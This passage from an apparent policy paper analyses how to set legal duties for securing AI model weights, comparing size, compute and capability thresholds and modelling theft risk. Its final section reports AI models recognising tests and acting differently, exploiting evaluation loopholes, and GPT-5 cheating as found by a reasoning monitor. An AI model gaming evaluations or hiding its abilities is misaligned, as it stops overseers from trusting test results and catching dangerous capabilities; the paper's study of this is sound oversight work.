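The risk of theft also rises with the number of holders. In Varian's model, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because a newcomer may have higher costs than any existing member. In the probability calculation, even careful newcomers add risk. Twenty holders, each with a 2% chance of theft, have a 33.2% chance of at least one theft, about the same as five excellent holders and one bad one.

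This strengthens the case for shared hosting. If ten small firms each guard their own weights and each faces a 2% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 18.3%, compared with 2% if a single host with the same risk holds all ten models. A break-in at the host could expose all ten, but if the models have the same dangerous ability, stealing all of them adds little to what the thief could do with one.

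### A thief who can choose

The gap between holders matters more when thieves can choose their targets. Suppose one thief makes one serious attempt a year, and the 2% and 30% are now the chances that the attempt succeeds.

| Success rates | Thief picks at random | Thief picks the easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| Five holders at 2%, one at 30% | 6.7% | 30% |
| Five holders at 1%, one at 30% | 5.8% | 30% |
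| All six at 2% | 2% | 2% |

If a thief picks the easiest target, extra security at the large firms achieves nothing until the small firm is just as secure. It could even drive more thieves to the small firm. In the earlier example, halving the large firms' risk cut the total from 36.7% to 33.4%. If the deterred thieves turned to the small firm and raised its risk from 30% to 33.5%, that gain would disappear.

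Varian's model of an attack has one attacker and one defender, so it does not cover how thieves choose targets, but applying it to each firm separately suggests where they would concentrate. In the model, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the amount at stake. Suppose a unit of effort costs everyone $1 million and a stolen model is worth $100 million to a thief, whichever firm it comes from. Alder would lose $500 million in a theft, so its ratio is 0.002 against the thief's 0.01, and the thief gives up. Birch would lose only $50 million, so its ratio is 0.02, and the thief keeps attacking even though Birch defends itself as hard as it can.

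A size threshold may help thieves choose a target, because the statute is public and a thief who can estimate a firm's revenue can guess whether the law requires it to protect its weights. But thieves may not know which small firms have dangerous models, and an intelligence agency that wants the most advanced model may have to attack the large firm that built it.

### How far large developers accept the argument

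Google accepts much of this reasoning. It thinks its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopted them. It also thinks the whole field must adopt SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

Google's claim fits a thief who picks the easiest target, but it is too strong for the independent thefts in the first example. If one large holder cut its risk from 2% to 1% and nobody else did anything, the total risk would fall by about 0.65 percentage points. At $10 billion per theft, that prevents $65 million of expected harm a year. The same improvement would prevent $100 million if the firm were the only holder. The other holders reduce the value of the improvement by about a third, but it would still be worth buying for $20 million.

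If every company used Google's exception for matching the security that others give similar models, they could all settle at the same low level, and none would have a reason to be the first to improve its security. A legal minimum would stop them from settling below it.

Anthropic used a related argument to justify changing its policy. It described the version that took effect in May 2025 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten version on February 24. According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and changed SL4 from a standard for its own future models to a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not lower any protections already in place.

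The old promise was always conditional. GovAI found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strong future protections that it could weaken if competitors did less, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

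Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That is mainly an argument about competition. Anthropic may fall behind a careless rival if it is cautious, but the rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's own weights easier to steal. The argument is a better reason to avoid a long pause than to accept weak security, although it applies partly to security too, because SL4 would slow research.

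Anthropic's remaining conditional promises apply to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protection, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak protection, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

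This gap now exists in practice. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold, a judgment it based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at that threshold but does not promise it.

Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay to its latest model on November 30, without waiting for its competitors. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the public release and limits on employees' use, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training of at least six weeks. According to CyberScoop, the company was worried about misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking. The delay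 is evidence that a large developer will sometimes act alone, but not that it would pay for SL4 if its competitors did not.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks one firm's example can improve the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls this a "Race to the Top" and cites recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

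In Varian's model, if one firm sets an example by moving first and the others can see what it does, the group avoids outcomes where each firm does little because the others do. But the group still does no more than its least willing member would choose. Amodei's method could overcome this limit by giving other firms more to gain from good security. It is likely to work best on companies that compete with Anthropic for staff, and less well on Birch or on a fund that buys Birch's weights in a bankruptcy. Amodei also wants legislation.

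In security research, by contrast, only the best effort needs to succeed, because one firm's published discovery can help every holder of model weights. A company can therefore do a lot of good by funding such research, as Anthropic promises to do, even if its competitors contribute nothing.

### Which lighter tiers create a weak link

The objection applies only among holders of comparably dangerous models. Even if Dogwood's spelling tutor is easy to steal, stealing it brings nobody closer to having a biological weapon, so Dogwood's light duty does not weaken Alder's protection.

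Suppose that a holder's yearly risk of theft is 2% with full protection and 30% with light protection. Under a size rule, Alder's risk would be 2% and Birch's 30%, so the chance that someone steals a dangerous model would be 31.4%. Under a capability rule, both would be at 2%, and the chance would be 4.0%. Cedar and Dogwood don't affect either figure because their models are harmless. The capability rule also has a light tier, but it contains no dangerous models.

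A small firm with a harmless model can still be a weak link if it gives thieves a way into another firm's systems, as a cloud provider did at Fireworks. If Dogwood supplied software to Alder, a thief might break into Dogwood to reach Alder's weights. Forcing Dogwood to guard its spelling tutor would not protect those weights, so Alder's duty should then cover its connections to suppliers, as RAND's supplier reviews do.

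Large steps between capability tiers can also create a weak link. Suppose a law requires SL4 for models that score 80 or more on a test of weapons knowledge and SL2 for the rest. A thief who can't break into an SL4 facility could steal a model that scores 79 and might improve it with further training. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by using more tiers or by raising protection before a model reaches the threshold. Google similarly sets "alert thresholds" in its tests slightly below its critical levels, so that it can prepare a response before a model reaches those levels.

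At the other extreme, a developer that publishes its weights is like a holder with a 100% chance of theft. The formula then gives 100% no matter what the other holders do. This fits the EU Code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one.

### Dangerous models in the wrong tier

The objection also applies to capability tiers when a regulator or developer mistakes a dangerous model for a harmless one. The model then gets light protection, and a thief can take it as easily as if the law had exempted its developer for being small.

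Suppose six firms hold equally dangerous models, and the yearly risk of theft is 2% for a correctly classified model and 30% for a misclassified one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one theft rises quickly with the share of dangerous models that the tests miss.

| Dangerous models missed | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| 5% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 25.6% |
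| 20% | 37.8% |

At a 20% miss rate, the capability rule does slightly worse than a size rule that exempts one of the six firms, under which the chance of a theft was 36.7%. In this example, the capability rule is safer only if the tests miss fewer than about one dangerous model in five. If the size rule exempted two firms, the chance of a theft would rise to 54.8%, and the tests could miss more dangerous models before the capability rule stopped being safer.

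A dangerous model misclassified as safe may be harder for thieves to find than one that is exempt because its developer is small. A size threshold publicly shows which kind of firm is exempt, but if the regulator does not know that a model is dangerous, thieves may not know either. This advantage is smaller when the model is on sale, because a thief can pay to use it and test what it can do. An employee who has noticed the dangerous ability could also steal the weights or tell someone who would.

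Regulators can move a misclassified model to a higher tier once they discover the mistake, though this helps only if they do it before anyone steals the weights. Under a size rule, by contrast, Birch would stay exempt until it grew or lawmakers changed the threshold.

Classification can be difficult even for a large developer with outside help. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, the level set in its threshold for automated research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the claim using confidential company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration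 of 1.97 times from Anthropic's own figures, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. If a law required SL4 only when acceleration reached a factor of two, a difference of 0.03 would determine how well the company had to protect its weights.

Some errors may be deliberate, or at least suit the developer. GovAI reports that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that legal duties would have the same effect. The incentive would be strongest for small firms that could not pay for SL4. One developer that avoided looking for dangerous abilities could become the weak link for all the others.

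## Do size and training compute track the hazard of a model?

A size exemption is safe only while small developers hold no dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this condition may not last. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that revenue is already an unreliable guide to what a developer's model can do. Training compute is a better guide, but it keeps getting less reliable as training methods improve.

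### A low-revenue developer with a hacking model

The clearest case is Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, which warned in August 2026 that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote an expert who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

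The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $104.8 million, about a fifth of California's threshold for a large developer. Yet Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares this with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

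Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a more practical test. Software makers sometimes publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. In the test, GLM-5.3 used such fixes for the Firefox browser to build working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The CyberGym score probably overstates the model's hacking ability. On Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2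 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

A six-month lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not make a dangerous ability harmless. If a model needed strong protection in February, an equally capable one may still need it in August, unless someone has published comparable weights by then.

Z.ai is small only in revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that it lost $680 million in 2025, and that investors valued another Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, at $10 billion in January 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 unsettled American developers six months later. Both companies are more like Elm, the invented firm with a large budget and no revenue, than like Birch. They are good evidence against revenue thresholds but weaker evidence against thresholds based on research spending.

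Z.ai also publishes its weights, so thieves had little reason to steal GLM-5.3 after its release. The weights were most worth stealing in the weeks before. Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. If it keeps a less restricted version for them, that version is still worth stealing.

A size exemption is therefore most harmful when a small developer keeps its weights private and its model is ahead of every downloadable model in some dangerous ability. More companies would fit that description if those that now publish their weights stopped doing so. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered over its own.

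### How fast the compute requirement falls

Even Birch could train a dangerous model if training became cheap enough. Developers keep finding better algorithms, data and training methods that achieve the same ability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI, cites estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

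Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where such a number comes from. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so they have the same *b*, and comparing the small ones with the large ones gives *k*. The average *k* across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is roughly 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

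The range around that estimate is 1 to 50, largely because *k* differs across the three Llama families. Two of them imply a yearly fall by a factor of four or five, and the third implies a factor of twenty.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, but a small company trying to catch up would have strong reason to use distillation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes closer to that company's situation. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each capability level fell over time. A reply to the essay on LessWrong argues that 60× per year is too high but that the more familiar 3× is too low.

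Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one researcher's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a much smaller gain, about 1.6 times a year, from better algorithms when the data and model size stay fixed.

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. If efficiency triples each year, the ability will need 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations in two years. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

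| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Compute needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | Low end of Barnett's range | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

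At the tripling rate, the training compute needed for a given ability would fall from California's threshold to below the European Union's lower one in about 25 months. At MIRI's rate it would take seven months, so a yearly review of the threshold would be too slow.

The money needed falls too. Suppose the final training run costs $200 million today. With efficiency tripling each year, a run that produces the same ability would cost $22 million in two years and $2.5 million in four, even if chips got no cheaper. Birch might find investors for $2.5 million, but it would also have to pay for experiments. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai and its Chinese rival MiniMax used much more computing on experiments than on final runs.

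Small developers may also gain less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which language models now use. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. But the paper extrapolates to 10^23 operations from experiments that stopped at 10^18. It also leaves out improvements in data and later training, which a small company can use.

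The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling faster than the training compute required, and the two trends are easy to confuse. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Epoch AI found that this cost had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5 to 10 times a year, and attributes only about 3 times a year to better algorithms and the rest to economic forces and cheaper hardware. Using 13 in the threshold calculation would give 5.9 × 10^23 operations after two years, about a nineteenth of the figure for tripling.

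The falling price matters for weight security in another way, because it lets more people afford to run a stolen model.

### Borrowing ability from another model

The size of a developer's training run can be a poor guide to its model's ability if much of that ability came from another developer's model. In distillation, another developer has already done the compute-intensive training. DeepSeek, for example, used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models.

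Epoch AI estimates that this requires around four billion tokens of data. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter version would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. That version scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%, so a developer can shrink the model only so far before it loses much of this ability.

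Epoch AI thinks distillation probably cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. It expects much larger savings for a developer that wants only a few narrow abilities. Those larger savings matter here because a hacker or weapon-maker may need only one ability.

Developers can also distil closed models by paying to use them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount used with R1. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini to find out how it worked.

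A distilled copy of a closed model is an attractive target because the original is well guarded. If Birch distilled Alder's model and kept the result private, a thief who could not break into Alder might settle for Birch's slightly weaker version. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

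Distillation has limits. The largest developers can keep their strongest models for internal use or selected customers, which stops outsiders from collecting the outputs. Epoch AI also doubts that copying outputs is enough to produce broad reasoning ability, which usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model also avoids the largest expense, because someone else has already paid to train the weights. Later training can add a lot of capability, as GLM-5.3 illustrates. Z.ai's release notes, *GLM-5.3*, attribute every improvement over GLM-5.2 to training done after the base model was complete. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws, and its hacking ability developed faster than Z.ai expected.

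Z.ai was building on its own model, GLM-5.2, but the weights were already public, so another company with enough skill and compute could have started from them and kept its improved version private. A rule that counted only that company's own training might leave out most of the compute used to develop the improved model.

### Computation at the time of use

On many tasks, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 become more accurate as users spend more on running them, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Measures of training compute don't include that spending.

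The danger of a stolen model depends partly on the thief's budget, which the developer cannot know when it calculates its training compute. One of AISI's hacking tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, an attempt using the full allowance of 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the cheaper models did not always get as far. A criminal group could afford many attempts.

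Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by total training compute would have put the older model first.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws built around large initial training runs may become less effective as developers find other ways to improve models. The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and Caputo thinks regulators would have to interpret that phrase very broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable. More companies might also reach the frontier, so regulators could no longer rely on monitoring a few well-known companies.

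Training compute can still matter. Barnett points out that if a dangerous ability takes a lot of computing power to use, perhaps only large data centres can supply it. A thief without access to one would then get less from the stolen weights, although a state probably would have access.

### Specialised biological models

A specialised biological model learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences instead of general text. It might help a scientist design a new protein but be unable to write a letter. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) generally favour compute thresholds but acknowledge that specialised models can be exceptions to the rule that bigger models are better.

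Suppose a small laboratory trains a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of sequence data. Training would take 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula, about 1/1,700 of California's threshold and 1/170 of the European one. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the final run would cost about $125,000. The laboratory would look the same as thousands of harmless small organisations in both revenue and research spending.

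President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The hypothetical laboratory's model would have fallen slightly below even the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's law and the EU's rules for the most capable models both apply only to general-purpose models, so lowering their compute thresholds would not extend them to models built only for biology. Lawmakers would need a separate definition for those, and would need to avoid burdening the many researchers whose models predict protein shapes or improve industrial enzymes. A compute threshold low enough to include the dangerous biological models would also include many of these researchers' models, so a test of the model's abilities has the most to add in biology.

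The protection a model needs also depends on who is likely to steal it. A protein-design model may be useless to someone without laboratory training but useful to a skilled weapons team, so by Anthropic's and Google's reasoning it may need stronger protection than a model that mainly helps novices.

### What a developer can leave out of the count

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by choosing how they count compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that a narrow method may omit work that contributed to the finished model, such as preparing data, training a stronger model for distillation, or developing versions the company later discards.

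Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, even though V3 had benefited from distillation from R1. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which recommend counting only end-to-end training and excluding repeated computations and discarded branches.

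An invented project shows how much this can matter. Suppose Elm does the following work on a model.

| Work | Operations | Narrow count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| Later training on reasoning tasks | 1.5 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | 2.5 × 10^25 | Left out | Included |
| Versions that Elm abandoned | 1.0 × 10^25 | Left out | Included |
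| Work repeated after a crash | 0.5 × 10^25 | Left out | Included |
| Total | | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 |

The full count puts Elm above 10^26 and the narrow count puts it well below, though the weights are identical. Casper and colleagues favour the full count, with an itemised report that an auditor can check. They would exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, so that testing a model more thoroughly doesn't bring its developer under the law.

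For weight security, a count of all training compute can be less informative than a partial one. The compute Elm uses to repeat work after a crash reflects its large budget but doesn't make the model more dangerous. Training the teacher model does add to the hazard, because the teacher's abilities pass into the weights that a thief would take. Discarded versions are harder to classify, since choosing the best of several attempts may improve the result.

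Casper and colleagues would not count the cost of open models that a developer gets free from others, because the developer can rarely find out how much compute went into them and anyone can already use them. On its own, this exemption would let a company publish a half-finished model, download it again and count only the remaining work. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for instance within six months before the new project began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that partners cannot divide one project between them.

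Compute and money are also partly interchangeable. Machine-generated training data is cheap but takes a lot of compute to produce, so a developer near a compute threshold could buy more human-written data, which is expensive but uses no compute. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one brings a project under the law. That would make evasion harder, but it would not help with Birch's distilled model, which requires little money or compute.

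### The lead of the largest developers

The most capable models still come from a few very large companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general capability index with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and another OpenAI model with 162. In AISI's tests, the models most capable at hacking have consistently been closed.

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimated, in *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026), that China's six leading firms together had about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

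A developer with less compute also has no obvious way to close the gap. Epoch AI considers whether such companies could innovate faster, copy published methods or distil stronger models. Larger rivals can do the first two just as well, and distillation would probably narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

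According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it closer to eight months.

This evidence supports concentrating inspectors on the largest developers, because they will usually be the first to reach a new dangerous ability. It gives less support for permanently exempting smaller developers, because a company eight months behind can still reach a dangerous ability that the leaders reached last year. Among smaller developers, the main risk comes from followers that keep their weights private and specialists that are ahead in one dangerous field.

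### Compute as a first filter

In comments the Institute for Law & AI published as their personal views, Arnold and Bernardo conclude that compute combined with other measures is preferable for now to developer-level thresholds. They want a threshold to track risk, resist evasion, be clear to the companies it covers and adapt as technology changes.

They think compute does fairly well on the first three criteria. It correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, and a model with more training tends to perform better than one with less when both use the same amount of compute to run. Developers usually know their training compute to within a factor of ten, so most can tell whether they are above the threshold. Revenue is at least as clear, but Z.ai and Elm show that it tracks a model's abilities only loosely.

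Compute does worst on adaptability. Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed compute threshold to become obsolete. They recommend scheduled reviews by a body with enough expertise, guided by a clause stating which models the law is meant to cover. Keeping up with a particular dangerous ability would require lowering the threshold, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act did not let officials do.

Lowering a compute threshold brings in more models that pose no comparable danger. Maldonado, who objects to fixed compute thresholds, cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years to keep covering the same ability, and it would then cover many more models. Raising the threshold to keep the list short would miss small models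 that had become dangerous, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

Arnold and Bernardo therefore recommend using compute as the initial filter and capability evaluations as the second test. A weight security duty targets a particular risk, and they note that rules of this kind may have to cover distilled and modified models, even if regulators combine the paperwork for near-identical ones.

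They also suggest that smaller companies might file certain reports without having to run the same evaluations as large ones. A short screening test could keep a model like Birch's from going unnoticed under this allowance, as it could under Anthropic's similar one. A law could require the test from anyone who distils a stronger model, adds hazardous data to an open one or trains on biological sequences, however much compute they use.

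## Can capability be measured in time to set a duty?

Capability tests could catch dangerous models that revenue and compute thresholds miss, but developers can only run them once a model exists, when someone could already steal its weights. The results may also be so uncertain that the developer, an outside evaluator and the government each interpret them differently.

### From the first checkpoint to a secure facility

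During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is a working model, and the later ones may have most of the finished model's abilities. Developers usually run the full tests afterwards. Google runs parts of its risk process on checkpoints, but its policy requires a full assessment of a new frontier model only before its first external release. Putting strong security in place takes even longer, and reaching SL5 takes years.

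Suppose Birch's project is subject to a law that requires SL3 once a test shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training begins |
| 3 | A checkpoint has the dangerous ability, but nobody knows |
| 6 | Birch finishes training and the evaluation begins |
| 8 | The evaluator reports the ability and the duty starts |
| 20 | Birch finishes building SL3 security |

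The dangerous weights spend 17 months under light protection. At the 30% yearly risk of theft assumed earlier, the chance that someone steals them in that time is 1 − 0.7^(17/12), or about 40%. Under full protection, with a yearly risk of 2%, the chance would be about 3%.

Faster testing alone would help only a little. If the evaluator found the ability on the day it appeared, Birch would still need 12 months to build its defences, and the risk would be 30%. In this example, having a secure host ready would help more. If the result still came in month 8 but Birch could move the weights to the host within a month, the risk would be 16%.

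A secure facility can take so long to build that it is no longer needed when it is finished. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so Birch might pay for a facility only for someone to publish a comparable model before the work was done.

### Acting before the result

One remedy is for the developer to forecast a model's capabilities before training starts, using the planned compute and smaller models made with the same recipe. A forecast is the only evidence available before the first checkpoint, but it can be badly wrong. Anthropic's original policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques.

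Forecasts of the whole field are uncertain too. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best software time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called this forecast much too low, because the estimate for Anthropic's newest model had jumped from about 5 hours to about 12 in under three months. In November METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The January forecast may have been fairly good, but a regulator using it would have had reason to abandon it in the spring.

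A second remedy is an early-warning test with an alert below the dangerous level, like those that Google uses. The gap has to be wide enough to leave time to strengthen security before capability reaches the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every *d* months and security takes *L* months to build, the alert should be set at the dangerous level divided by 2^(*L*/*d*).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The table uses that rate and an invented danger level of 40 hours. Time horizons mostly measure software work, so the figures illustrate the method and would not transfer directly to biology.

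| Time needed to build security | Gap between alert and danger level | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4 hours |
| 24 months | 102 times | 24 minutes |

The measurements are not precise enough for the wider gaps. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, so the uncertainty was larger than the gap needed for a year's warning.

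Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An alert at 24 minutes would fall in that range, where two models of almost the same ability can have very different time horizons.

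Google treats its gap as adjustable. It may test more often or change its alert thresholds if models improve faster than expected, and it may raise a threshold if a model that triggered it turns out to be far from the dangerous level. A law could allow the same adjustments, but a small firm would struggle to plan around a threshold that keeps changing.

The third remedy is to let the duty rise during training. A developer would name a secure host before the run, keep every checkpoint at SL2, and run quick tests at set intervals. If a test set off the alert, the developer would move the weights to the host until a full evaluation cleared them. This reverses the usual default, because the developer protects the model while its capability is still unknown. Hosting for the four months between an alert and a result might cost Birch $2.4 million, if the host charged what SL3's minimum security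 team costs. That is a lot for a firm of forty people, but far less than building the same protection for a model that might prove harmless. The arrangement works only if a host has space available.

### What a test can miss

Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A model may fail a test that it would have passed with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

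The number of attempts can change the result of an evaluation. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in weapon design on 5% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. A thief who runs the stolen weights 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one correct solution, and can use it if they recognise that it is correct. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in testing, and says its evaluations therefore need to be conservative.

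Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that both this behaviour and the exploitation of loopholes in evaluations have become more common. They warn that developers may fail to detect dangerous abilities before release. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating but suggested the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. An evaluator who asked Birch the same questions might find that nobody there had checked.

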